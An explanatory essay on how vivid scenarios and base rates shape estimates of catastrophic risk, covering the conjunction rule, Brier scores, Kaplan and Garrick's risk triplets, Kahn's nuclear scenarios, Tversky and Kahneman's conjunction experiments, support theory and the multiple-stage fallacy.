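# Vivid scenarios and base rates in judging catastrophic risk from technology

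## Scenarios, base rates and the rules of probability that join them

People judge the risk of a technological catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a reactor accident, using scenarios and base rates. A scenario describes a course of events leading to an outcome, including causes and intermediate steps. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases, which a forecaster uses as a starting estimate. The two often lead to different estimates. A detailed scenario can make a catastrophe seem more likely, although adding a detail cannot raise the probability that the whole scenario occurs. Counting past cases avoids this error, but a new technology has few past cases to count.

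Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that any state will use a nuclear weapon in war within the next ten years. The first reads a story in which two warships collide near a disputed island, a submarine commander loses contact with his capital, and he fires a nuclear torpedo at the fleet he believes is hunting him. Each step follows naturally from the one before, and the forecaster puts the chance at 30%. The second reads no story and instead counts the eighty years from 1946 to 2025, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon in war. Even if the chance were 1% a year, eighty years would pass without nuclear use about 45% of the time, so she does not conclude that the chance is zero. She settles on 1% a year, or a little under 10% for the decade.

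The two forecasters are imaginary, but real strategists' scenarios also differ from the historical record. Michaels (2024) asked in *Politically unthinkable* why the scenarios behind deterrence strategy include nuclear use when none has occurred in practice since 1945.

### Terms, and a way to score forecasts

Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reported that scholars who study the future admit to confusion about what "scenario" means. Here it means an outcome and a route to it. For example, Maria's alarm fails, the first bus is full, and she misses her train.

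If the railway cancelled 10 of the last 200 weekday trains from Maria's station, the base rate of cancellation is 5%. The 200 weekday trains are the reference class, the set of past cases from which she counts. If she had counted only trains on snowy mornings, she would probably have found a higher rate. Choosing the reference class is often the hardest part of using a base rate. The second forecaster made such a choice when she started her count in 1946. If she had started in 1945, her count would have included Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving one year of nuclear use in eighty-one.

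Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, though. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

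The most common score for probability forecasts also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade their forecasts. Part of the difficulty, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote, lay in agreeing on a scale of goodness at all. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as a mean of squared errors:

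Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday and a 30% chance on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday, her errors are 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and her score is the mean of the squares, 0.065. A colleague who said 50% on both days scores 0.25. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

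Because the errors are squared, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but states f can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on f, and it is zero when f = p. She can therefore expect a worse score if she states a probability higher or lower than the one she believes.

The Brier score is less useful for the question about nuclear weapons. If the decade passes without nuclear use, the forecaster who said 30% scores 0.09 and the one who said 10% scores 0.01. If a state does use a weapon, the scores are 0.49 and 0.81. Neither result would show whose method was better, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Brier scores become informative over dozens or hundreds of questions, and catastrophes are too rare to provide that many.

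### Three rules of probability

Write P(A) for the probability that A happens. The conjunction rule is

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of A alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. This is true however naturally B seems to follow from A. People break the rule often enough in experiments that psychologists have named the error the conjunction fallacy.

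Conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the chance of a naval crisis this decade is 20%, and the chance of a naval crisis that leads to nuclear use is 3%, then the chance of nuclear use given a crisis is 0.03 / 0.20, or 15%. Rearranging the formula gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Applying this rule repeatedly gives the probability of a whole story, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on all the steps before it. A story of six steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has a 26% chance of coming true in full. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%.

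The probability of each event in a scenario should be conditional on the events before it. A submarine commander seldom loses contact with his capital in an ordinary week, but he is far more likely to lose it during a sea battle. Multiplying the ordinary-week probabilities would therefore make the scenario look much less probable than it is.

The law of total probability runs from scenarios back to the outcome. Divide the future into possibilities S₁ to Sₙ that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. Then, for an outcome C,

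P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ).

We get the overall chance of an outcome by multiplying the chance of each possibility by the chance of the outcome if that possibility occurs, then adding the results. Here is the calculation with invented figures for nuclear use over ten years.

| What happens in the decade | Probability | Probability of nuclear use in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
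| A naval or border crisis between nuclear powers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| No such crisis, but a false warning of attack that leaders believe for a time | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Anything else | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.055 |

The first forecaster's story accounts for very little of the top row. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crisis over that particular island, a 30% chance that such a crisis begins with a collision, a 10% chance that a commander then loses contact, and a 20% chance that he then fires. The product is 0.00012, or about one in 8,300. The outcome that the story illustrates has a probability of 5.5%, more than 450 times as high. The story is one of thousands of routes to nuclear war, so it is a mistake to dismiss nuclear war because this story is far-fetched. It is also a mistake to believe in the outcome because the story is convincing, without looking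 at the other rows and asking how large each one is.

Under these rules, a forecaster can't rate a story as more probable than the outcome it leads to, and her rows must add up. An answer of 30% can satisfy both rules. The numbers in the rows have to come from records or judgement.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Engineers who assessed nuclear power stations needed a bookkeeping system for exactly this kind of sum. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed one that universities still teach, as TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* shows. A risk analysis, on their definition, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage, and the risk is the whole set:

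R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

The triplet lists a scenario, its probability and its consequence separately. An analyst can therefore describe a scenario vividly and still assign it a very low probability, and a horrifying consequence is no reason to raise that probability. Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". Under that formula, a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equals the certainty of one death, and they thought that reducing such different prospects to a single number discarded too much information.

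They pointed out that each of their scenarios was really a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. Their lines are therefore much more like the rows of the table above than like the submarine story.

For an event that has never happened, pᵢ can express a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick called this "probability" and reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which they used to calibrate the scale. If a person draws blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, her confidence that the number will be 632 or less is defined as a probability of 0.632. She can then use the same scale to express her confidence in a one-time event. On this view, probability is the tool for handling a shortage of data, so a shortage is no reason to avoid it.

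Records still matter a great deal where they exist. To estimate how often a turbine at one plant will shut down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick used general engineering knowledge, the plant's own history, and the history of similar turbines in similar plants. The last of these is a reference class, though they did not call it that. They combined the three using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, the revised probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

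Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of 1975, had raised a harder problem. A finite list of scenarios can't cover infinitely many possibilities, and the critics worried about whatever the analysts had failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but added that it applied equally to every alternative to building reactors. Their remedy was to add a category, N + 1, for all "other" scenarios. The analyst starts with evidence that nothing in this category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would already be on the list.

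The longer a technology runs without an unimagined accident, the stronger the evidence that such accidents are rare. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that they occur once in 100 plant-years or once in 1,000. After 200 plant-years without one, Bayes' theorem cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 14%. After only 10 plant-years, the probability is still about 48%. The newest technologies have the shortest records, so the analyst's estimate for their "other" line stays close to its starting value. For these technologies, a scenario that moves a danger out of that line and onto the list may be the best information available.

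### Herman Kahn and substitute experience

A power station can be compared with similar plants, but nuclear war between two armed powers had no such record, so strategic planners turned to scenarios. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. In the 1950s RAND's analysts took the word "scenario" and the idea from Hollywood, according to a book extract published by Macmillan. Kahn called thermonuclear wars "unexperienced events" in his 1962 book *Thinking the Unthinkable*, which *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) quotes at length. He proposed using invented futures in place of the missing past, and called them "ersatz experience", a phrase that *Learning from the Future* (Scoblic, 2020) takes up.

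In one of Kahn's scenarios, which Galison reprints, a Soviet general assures Khrushchev that a surprise attack offers a good chance of escaping unharmed. Khrushchev objects that a spy or defector could warn the Americans, and that the officer at the other end of the telephone might pretend not to hear the order to fire. The dialogue is half a joke, but it exposes an obstacle that a table of missiles and targets would miss. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn founded after leaving RAND, says that one benefit of the method is that it forces analysts to deal with details they could otherwise avoid. It also describes scenarios as artificial "case histories" that partly make up for the lack of real ones, and denies that they are predictive devices.

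Around 1990, the US government had futurists imagine how people over the next 10,000 years might stumble into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico. One group wrote ten stories, and radiation escaped in nine of them. Galison quotes the group's explanation that inventing specific people and events was useful "to give a sense of credibility to the setting". The writers were looking for ways the site could fail so that others could design warnings against them, so their stories don't imply a 90% chance of a leak. The details that made the stories more credible also made each one less probable.

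Pierre Wack adapted Kahn's approach for business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, describes the method the planners inherited as a "non-calculative technique" for imagining alternative futures. Three camps still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to such futures and whether imagining them should change anyone's probability estimates. Some forecasters would start from base rates and heavily discount detailed scenarios, arguing that detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. Others would build scenarios in as much detail as they can, arguing that working through the steps uncovers dangers and mistaken assumptions that counting past cases could not reveal. Many scenario planners would assign no probabilities, because they use scenarios to prepare for several possible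 futures and distrust any figure for events without precedent.

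## The case for discounting detailed scenarios

Forecasters who discount detailed scenarios start from the conjunction rule, under which adding details to a scenario can never make it more probable. If a writer explains why a submarine commander lost contact with his capital before an attack, and what he feared when he did, the attack becomes more believable to readers, but the event described is less likely. If readers judge probability by how convincing a story is, a more skilful writer will mislead them more.

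The problem gets worse as the story gets longer. Ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, have only an 11% chance of all happening, yet a reader who checks them one at a time will find each one plausible. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%, and forecasters can rarely be that sure about politics or a new technology.

Judging probability by stories also distorts comparisons with less vivid possibilities. A story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, has a 35% chance of coming true. If a machine has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing this year, and any one failure stops it, the machine has a 40% chance of stopping. Its failure makes a poor story because no particular part is likely to fail. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that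 people who estimate probabilities from scenarios will judge a chain of likely steps more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Such people will trust careful plans too much and worry too little about the many small ways a plan can fail.

Someone can hold this view and still write scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to assess probabilities, which they called "highly misleading". The view also doesn't justify a low estimate for the outcome itself, because the 11% is the probability of only one route among many. Multiplication can also make an estimate too low if a forecaster underestimates each conditional probability, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy.

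### Linda, Poland and the California flood

The best-known evidence that detail persuades comes from a question about a fictional woman. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had majored in philosophy, and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule.

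Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness, the degree to which a case resembles a person's idea of a type. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and the students apparently judged resemblance rather than probability. When the researchers left out the description and mentioned only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

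A plausible cause, like a good likeness, can make a combination seem more probable than one of its parts. The researchers told 115 students about Mr. F., whom a health survey had picked at random from the adult men of British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% chose the combination. In another version, the combination was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and Mr. G., an unrelated man, was over 55. Mr. G.'s age could not affect Mr. F.'s heart, and the error rate fell to 29%.

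Adding a motive can similarly make an action seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, compared with 50% of students whose version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to raise the judged probability of an action when it explains the action, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Capable scenario writers look for causes that meet these conditions.

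To see whether forecasts are affected too, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates in April 1982 about events that might happen in 1983. Some estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the California description also fits the North American one, but the estimates for California were higher.

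The researchers ran the same kind of test in July 1982 on 115 people attending the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Participants also estimated the chance of a 30% drop in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

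| Outcome | Respondents | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Suspension of US-Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

The estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average. Respondents chose from nine categories running from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". All three differences were statistically significant.

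Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely an event is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations seems quite likely if Soviet troops enter Poland, and this higher probability raises the estimate for the whole scenario. The effect was smaller in the oil question, and they guessed that this was because anyone asked about a large drop in oil consumption thinks of a price rise anyway, so mentioning one adds little.

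### Why no forecaster saw both questions

Each forecaster in Istanbul answered only one version of the question about diplomatic relations. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design, and it resembles how people ordinarily encounter scenarios. A minister who reads a briefing about an invasion of Poland doesn't also get a version without the invasion, so she has nothing to compare her estimate with. She has no warning that it is too high, or that her estimate for the outcome alone would have been too low.

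Training in probability helps much more when people compare the two statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctoral students in decision science at Stanford a list of eight statements about Linda that included both "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", and 85% ranked the combination as more probable. In another test, 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses rated only those two statements, and 36% made the same error. When separate groups each saw only one of the two statements, trained and untrained people gave similar answers.

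The design also rules out one explanation that does not involve an error in reasoning. A person who sees both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", since the other option mentions feminism. The forecasters who read only about a suspension of relations saw no other option that could suggest Poland was excluded.

The design is limited, though, because no forecaster gave both estimates. The inconsistency appears only between the groups, not within any one forecaster's answers. Tversky and Kahneman used "conjunction fallacy" for direct comparisons and "conjunction error" for results inferred from separate groups. The forecasters who read about Poland had also received a reminder that the others lacked, which may have been useful.

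### Support theory and unpacking

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around the observation that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. In *Support Theory* (1994), two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The theory's central formula gives the judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

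Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to a person's mind when she reads that description. Suppose A can happen in two ways that do not overlap, A₁ and A₂. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the ways an event could happen is called unpacking. It can remind people of ways they had forgotten and make the ones they remembered more prominent, so they usually find more support for the listed parts together than for a summary of the event.

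Suppose a safety officer is judging whether a laboratory will accidentally release a dangerous virus in the next twenty years. "An accidental release" brings to mind evidence with a support of 2, and "no release" has a support of 18, so her estimate is 2/20, or 10%. A colleague then rephrases the question as "a release through a needle injury, a failed air filter or any other accident". These have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1.5, a total of 4, so her estimate rises to 4/22, or 18%. If the colleague had instead unpacked "no release" by listing all the safeguards that could contain an accident, its support might have risen from 18 to 28. Her estimate would then have fallen to 2/30, or about 7%, even though the laboratory is equally safe in all three cases.

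Unpacking differs from adding details to a story because the unpacked question still covers every accidental release, while a story about one failed filter covers far fewer cases. If the officer had overlooked the air filters, the higher answer may well be the better one. But the inequality sets no lower limit on s(A), so the support for a summary can fall below the support for one of its own parts, and a single vivid route can then seem more likely than the outcome it leads to. Lists can also inflate estimates even when each item looks reasonable, as Philip Tetlock found when experts worked through large sets of scenarios.

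Hypothetical insurance purchases can test whether such judgements affect what people would do with their money. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that people offered more for flight insurance that would pay out after an act of terrorism than for insurance that would pay out after a crash for any reason, although the broader policy pays whenever the narrower one does. People also offered more for hospital cover against "any disease or accident" than for cover against hospitalisation "for any reason".

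What people will pay for insurance is only indirect evidence of how likely they think an event is. They may have paid more for the terrorism policy because terrorism frightens them and insurance is some comfort, even if they did not think an attack likely. The hospital question is better evidence for the effect of unpacking, since "disease or accident" is hardly more frightening than "any reason".

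In later experiments, reported in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied whether the listed examples were typical of the category. Typical examples had no effect on estimates, but atypical ones lowered them. Heart disease is a typical natural cause of death, while asthma is an unusual one. A person who reads "asthma, flu or some other natural cause" may focus on asthma and flu and neglect the other causes. Support theory as Tversky and Koehler stated it cannot explain the lower estimates, because under that theory listing the parts should never reduce the support for the whole.

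In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found across six studies that listing details can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have those details in mind. A long description is harder to process, and people apparently take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Detail therefore persuades only under certain conditions, which the Polish invasion scenario met by supplying a strong cause in a few words. A forty-page scenario full of improbable accidents might not persuade people in the same way.

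### Good stories and burdensome details

The experimenters in these studies chose the details. Outside the laboratory, writers and film-makers choose which futures people hear about, and they prefer entertaining ones. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that because people meet the future mostly in fiction, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. He called this "good-story bias". A film in which heroes defeat an army of robots would sell more tickets than one in which humanity dies out suddenly, without warning or a struggle, but Bostrom thought that the sudden extinction might be much more probable.

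Bostrom proposes shifting probability from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones. This might raise the total probability of human extinction, because the boring routes to it could gain more than the dramatic ones lose. His argument therefore doesn't justify worrying less about catastrophe in general. He based it on reasoning about what people read and watch and did not measure the bias experimentally, so it supports a direction for the correction but not a size.

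Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposes a stricter discipline in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He wants listeners to separate the details of a prediction and ask of each one, "How do we know this detail?" He imagines a futurist who predicts that a war fought with nanotechnology will begin when China refuses to abide by an international control agreement. Evidence that such weapons are feasible supports one part of this prediction, but it does not show that China would be the country to refuse.

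He also suggested measuring improbability in bits, to get a feel for how much each added detail lowers a scenario's probability. The number of bits is the number of times one would have to halve 100% to reach the probability, so 1/2 is one bit and 1/16 is four bits. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding bits. In a 1981 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, 68% of respondents thought it more likely that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. If support for unwed mothers is four bits and the cuts add one, the combination is five bits, a probability of 1/32. A reader who averages the two claims will think that the believable one makes up for the unbelievable one, but adding its bits can never make the combination more likely than the unbelievable claim by itself. The bits for each later claim must be conditional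 on the earlier ones, so a detail that follows almost automatically adds almost no bits.

Yudkowsky recommended two remedies for the forecasters in Istanbul. They could have thought about all the reasons the superpowers might break off relations, which would have raised their estimate for a break alone. They could also have been wary of the word "and" in the detailed scenario, and cut their estimate for it by a factor of at least four. Which remedy a forecaster needs depends on which of the two estimates was wrong.

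### Wording and frequencies

Some psychologists deny that these experiments reveal an error. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons was that many statisticians apply probability only to frequencies in repeated trials, and Linda is a single person. On that view, neither answer about her can be right or wrong under probability theory.

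The argument would also defend the forecasters in Istanbul, but accepting it means giving up probabilities for one-time events. Anyone who treats probability as a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick did for reactor accidents, has to obey the conjunction rule or accept bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose a person believed both averages from Istanbul. She would charge $1.40 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if relations break down, and she would pay $4.70 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if Soviet troops invade Poland and relations break down. Whatever happened in 1983, she would lose at least $3.30.

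Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer made a different argument in 1999, based on the ambiguity of the word "probable", which in ordinary speech can mean plausible, believable or well supported by what the speaker has just said. Students who have read a description of Linda reasonably assume that the experimenter wants them to use it, so they choose the statement that makes more sense for such a woman. Asking how many women fit each statement removes the ambiguity, and most people then answer correctly.

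Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of the students, which is an error because the second group is part of the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, the error rate dropped to 25%.

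However, misunderstood wording cannot explain all of the results. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. In another experiment, whose instructions did not include the word "probability", 260 students chose a sequence of colours that might come up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with a green roll added at the front, so RGRRR must appear whenever GRGRRR does. Yet of the 125 students who played for a real $25 prize, 65% chose the longer sequence, which contained a higher proportion of green, the die's more common colour.

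Doctors made the same error about patients. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank the symptoms a patient might have by likelihood. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one above the rare symptom. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the question, and 60 said the patient could have symptoms besides the one named, so they had not taken the rare symptom to be the patient's only one.

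Hertwig and Gigerenzer's criticism applies most strongly to the very high error rates in the Linda problem. It applies less to the forecasters, who chose percentages from a numerical scale. Asking for frequencies might have helped them, but frequencies fit their question awkwardly. To estimate in how many of 1,000 years like 1983 the superpowers would break off relations, a forecaster would have to imagine the other 999.

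### Random noise in memory

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offered another explanation in 2014. On their account, people estimate probabilities by counting remembered cases, which respects the rules of probability, but they misread some of the cases at random. Let p be the true proportion of remembered cases that fit the question, and d the chance of misreading any one case. The average estimate will be

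p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With a 5% misreading rate, an event with a true proportion of 10% gets an average estimate of 14%. A combination with a true proportion of 9% averages 13.1%. The averages are in the right order, but they are so close that one person's estimates will be reversed quite often. This could account for some of the errors about heart attacks. Most men who have had a heart attack are over 55, so the combination is nearly as common as the heart attack alone, and a little noise can reverse the estimates.

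This simple kind of noise would reverse fewer than half of the answers, but 85% of students got the Linda problem wrong. It would also leave group averages in the right order, but the Istanbul averages were reversed. Costello and Watts later argued that estimates for combinations are noisier because people have more to misread. If the misreading rate for the combination rises to 7%, its average estimate becomes 14.7%, above the 14% for the single event. The extra noise can therefore explain the reversal, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to almost any result.

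If Costello and Watts are right, noise raises estimates of all small probabilities, including those for the plain outcome as well as the detailed scenario. A forecaster should then distrust both figures and rely more on written records where they exist. Asking more people would not help much, because averaging their estimates would not remove the upward bias.

### When detail comes from someone who knows

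In daily life, people often have good reason to believe a detailed account. Suppose one engineer warns that a dam will fail this winter, and another warns that it will fail this winter because a drain beneath the north wall has been blocked since March. The second warning describes a narrower event. But someone who has inspected the dam is more likely to mention the drain than someone who is guessing, so the detail is evidence that the second engineer has inspected it.

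An engineer's warning that a dam will fail because of a blocked drain can raise the probability of failure without violating the conjunction rule. The rule compares two events on the same information, and the warning adds information. Suppose the chance of failure was 1% before the warning, and the engineer is four times as likely to give it if the dam is going to fail as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of failure rises to about 4%. Failure because of the blocked drain is still no more likely than failure for any reason, but both are more likely than they were before the warning.

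Tversky and Kahneman considered a related defence, that a helpful speaker who is unsure of the facts gives up some certainty to be informative. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation, for example, may be more useful than the safer forecast of 3% to 12%. They accepted that people might reasonably prefer the more detailed statement about Linda if someone asked what she was doing these days. But they doubted that this explained errors in numerical estimates and bets, where only being right counts.

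Whether a detail should make a claim more believable depends on how the speaker got it. The engineer's claim about the drain is hard to fake because anyone can go and look. Someone writing a scenario set ten years ahead can name the country, the month and the commander without having observed anything, and no one can check them yet, so these details are no evidence that the writer is informed. A scenario may also contain a technical claim that experts can test today, such as that a particular valve would open under pressure. If the claim passes the test, it can justify a higher estimate of the outcome's probability.

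### How large should the discount be?

The Istanbul estimates cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. Suppose 0.47% was a fair estimate for an invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. A break for any reason was then at least as likely, so the forecasters who gave it 0.14% were too low by a factor of 3.4 or more, perhaps because they had not thought of Poland. In that case, the scenario improved the forecast, and discounting it would have made the forecast worse. If 0.14% was instead right for a break for any reason, the scenario's probability was at most 0.14%, and the 0.47% estimate needed a heavy discount. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was the likely result under either estimate.

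The ratio of 3.4 is also only the smallest correction that would make the estimates consistent. If the Poland scenario accounted for half the chance of a break in relations, it should have received half the probability of the plain outcome, and the estimates were off by a factor of 6.7. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about a question on word counts. Students guessed that four pages of a novel would contain 13.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", while other students guessed 4.7 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word in the first group belongs in the second. The estimates differ by a factor of about three, but the error is a factor of about six if only half of the words with "n" in that place end in "ing".

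The evidence therefore doesn't support using Yudkowsky's factor of four as a general rule. It comes from one question, and the same experimenters found ratios of 1.4 and 1.6 for other questions. They also designed their problems to produce the error, and warned that the results don't show how common it is. Sloman and colleagues and Redden and Frederick identified conditions in which added detail lowers estimates, and in those conditions a fixed penalty would make an existing error worse.

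These objections don't affect the conjunction rule or the finding that a plausible cause can make people judge a story more likely than its outcome alone. Forecasters can guard against this error without knowing the size of the bias by estimating the parts before the whole. When Tversky and Kahneman had students estimate the percentage of men who were over 55 before estimating the percentage who were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. When they also asked for numbers of men instead of percentages, it fell to 11%.

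For the question from Istanbul, a forecaster using this method would first estimate the chance of a break in relations for any reason, then the chance of an invasion, and then the chance of both. If her last estimate is higher than her first, she has to change one of them. She should raise the first if she had overlooked an invasion of Poland as a serious possible cause of a break, or lower the last if she had already allowed for it.

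## The case for building detailed scenarios

Forecasters who favour detailed scenarios worry most about causes nobody has thought of. Applying the conjunction rule would not have helped a forecaster in Istanbul notice that she had overlooked an invasion of Poland as a possible cause of a break in US-Soviet relations. They argue that people put the chance of an unprecedented event near zero because they can't picture it, and mistake this for evidence of safety. Writing out how the event could happen gives people something to assess.

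Writing out a detailed scenario can expose a hidden assumption in a risk estimate. Suppose a hospital director thinks there is almost no chance that her building will lose all power for a day, because there are generators on the roof. Then she writes out a flood hour by hour. The mains fail at two in the morning and the generators start, but the pumps that supply their fuel are in the basement, which is under water. She had assumed, without realizing it, that a flood could not stop the generators. This exact sequence of events is unlikely, but the weakness would matter in any flood that reached the basement.

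Building a detailed scenario can also lower a risk estimate. If a director can't describe how her building's basement would flood without assuming that two separate flood walls collapse, she has learned that the danger is smaller than it seemed.

### Why people neglect rare dangers

Experiments on rare losses give this view some support. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had people choose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons to sample their outcomes. The samplers typically pressed about fifteen times across both options. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, so many of them probably underestimated its likelihood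 or missed it.

Anyone born after 1945 has learned about nuclear deterrence in much the same way, by living through years in which the rare loss, a nuclear war, did not occur. The comparison is loose, because a 10% chance of losing points is neither very rare nor very frightening. The same research also found that people who read about a rare outcome tend to give it more weight than its probability justifies. A written scenario might therefore lead people to overestimate a risk they had neglected.

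Telling people a tiny probability doesn't stop them from neglecting the risk. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked groups of people to rate the risk of a chemical plant. They gave each group a different chance of a fatal accident, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The ratings were much the same, although the highest risk was 100 times the lowest. People could tell the risks apart only when given fairly rich context, such as comparisons with accidents they already had some feeling for. This supports describing the circumstances of a danger, but it also suggests that a scenario needs a comparison with a familiar risk, which many scenarios lack.

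The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener applied similar psychology to governments in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argued that voters and officials respond to disasters they remember, so they neglect catastrophes too unfamiliar to come to mind, even when experts are worried. These three works give reasons to suspect that an estimate made without a scenario is too low, but none of them tested whether writing one makes the estimate more accurate.

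### How multiplying steps can understate a risk

A forecaster can also underestimate the probability of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps and setting the probability of each step too low. This error is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose six things must happen, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all six is 53%. If she cautiously lowers each figure to 60%, she gets less than 5%. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but her total is too low by a factor of eleven.

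Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied about 75%.

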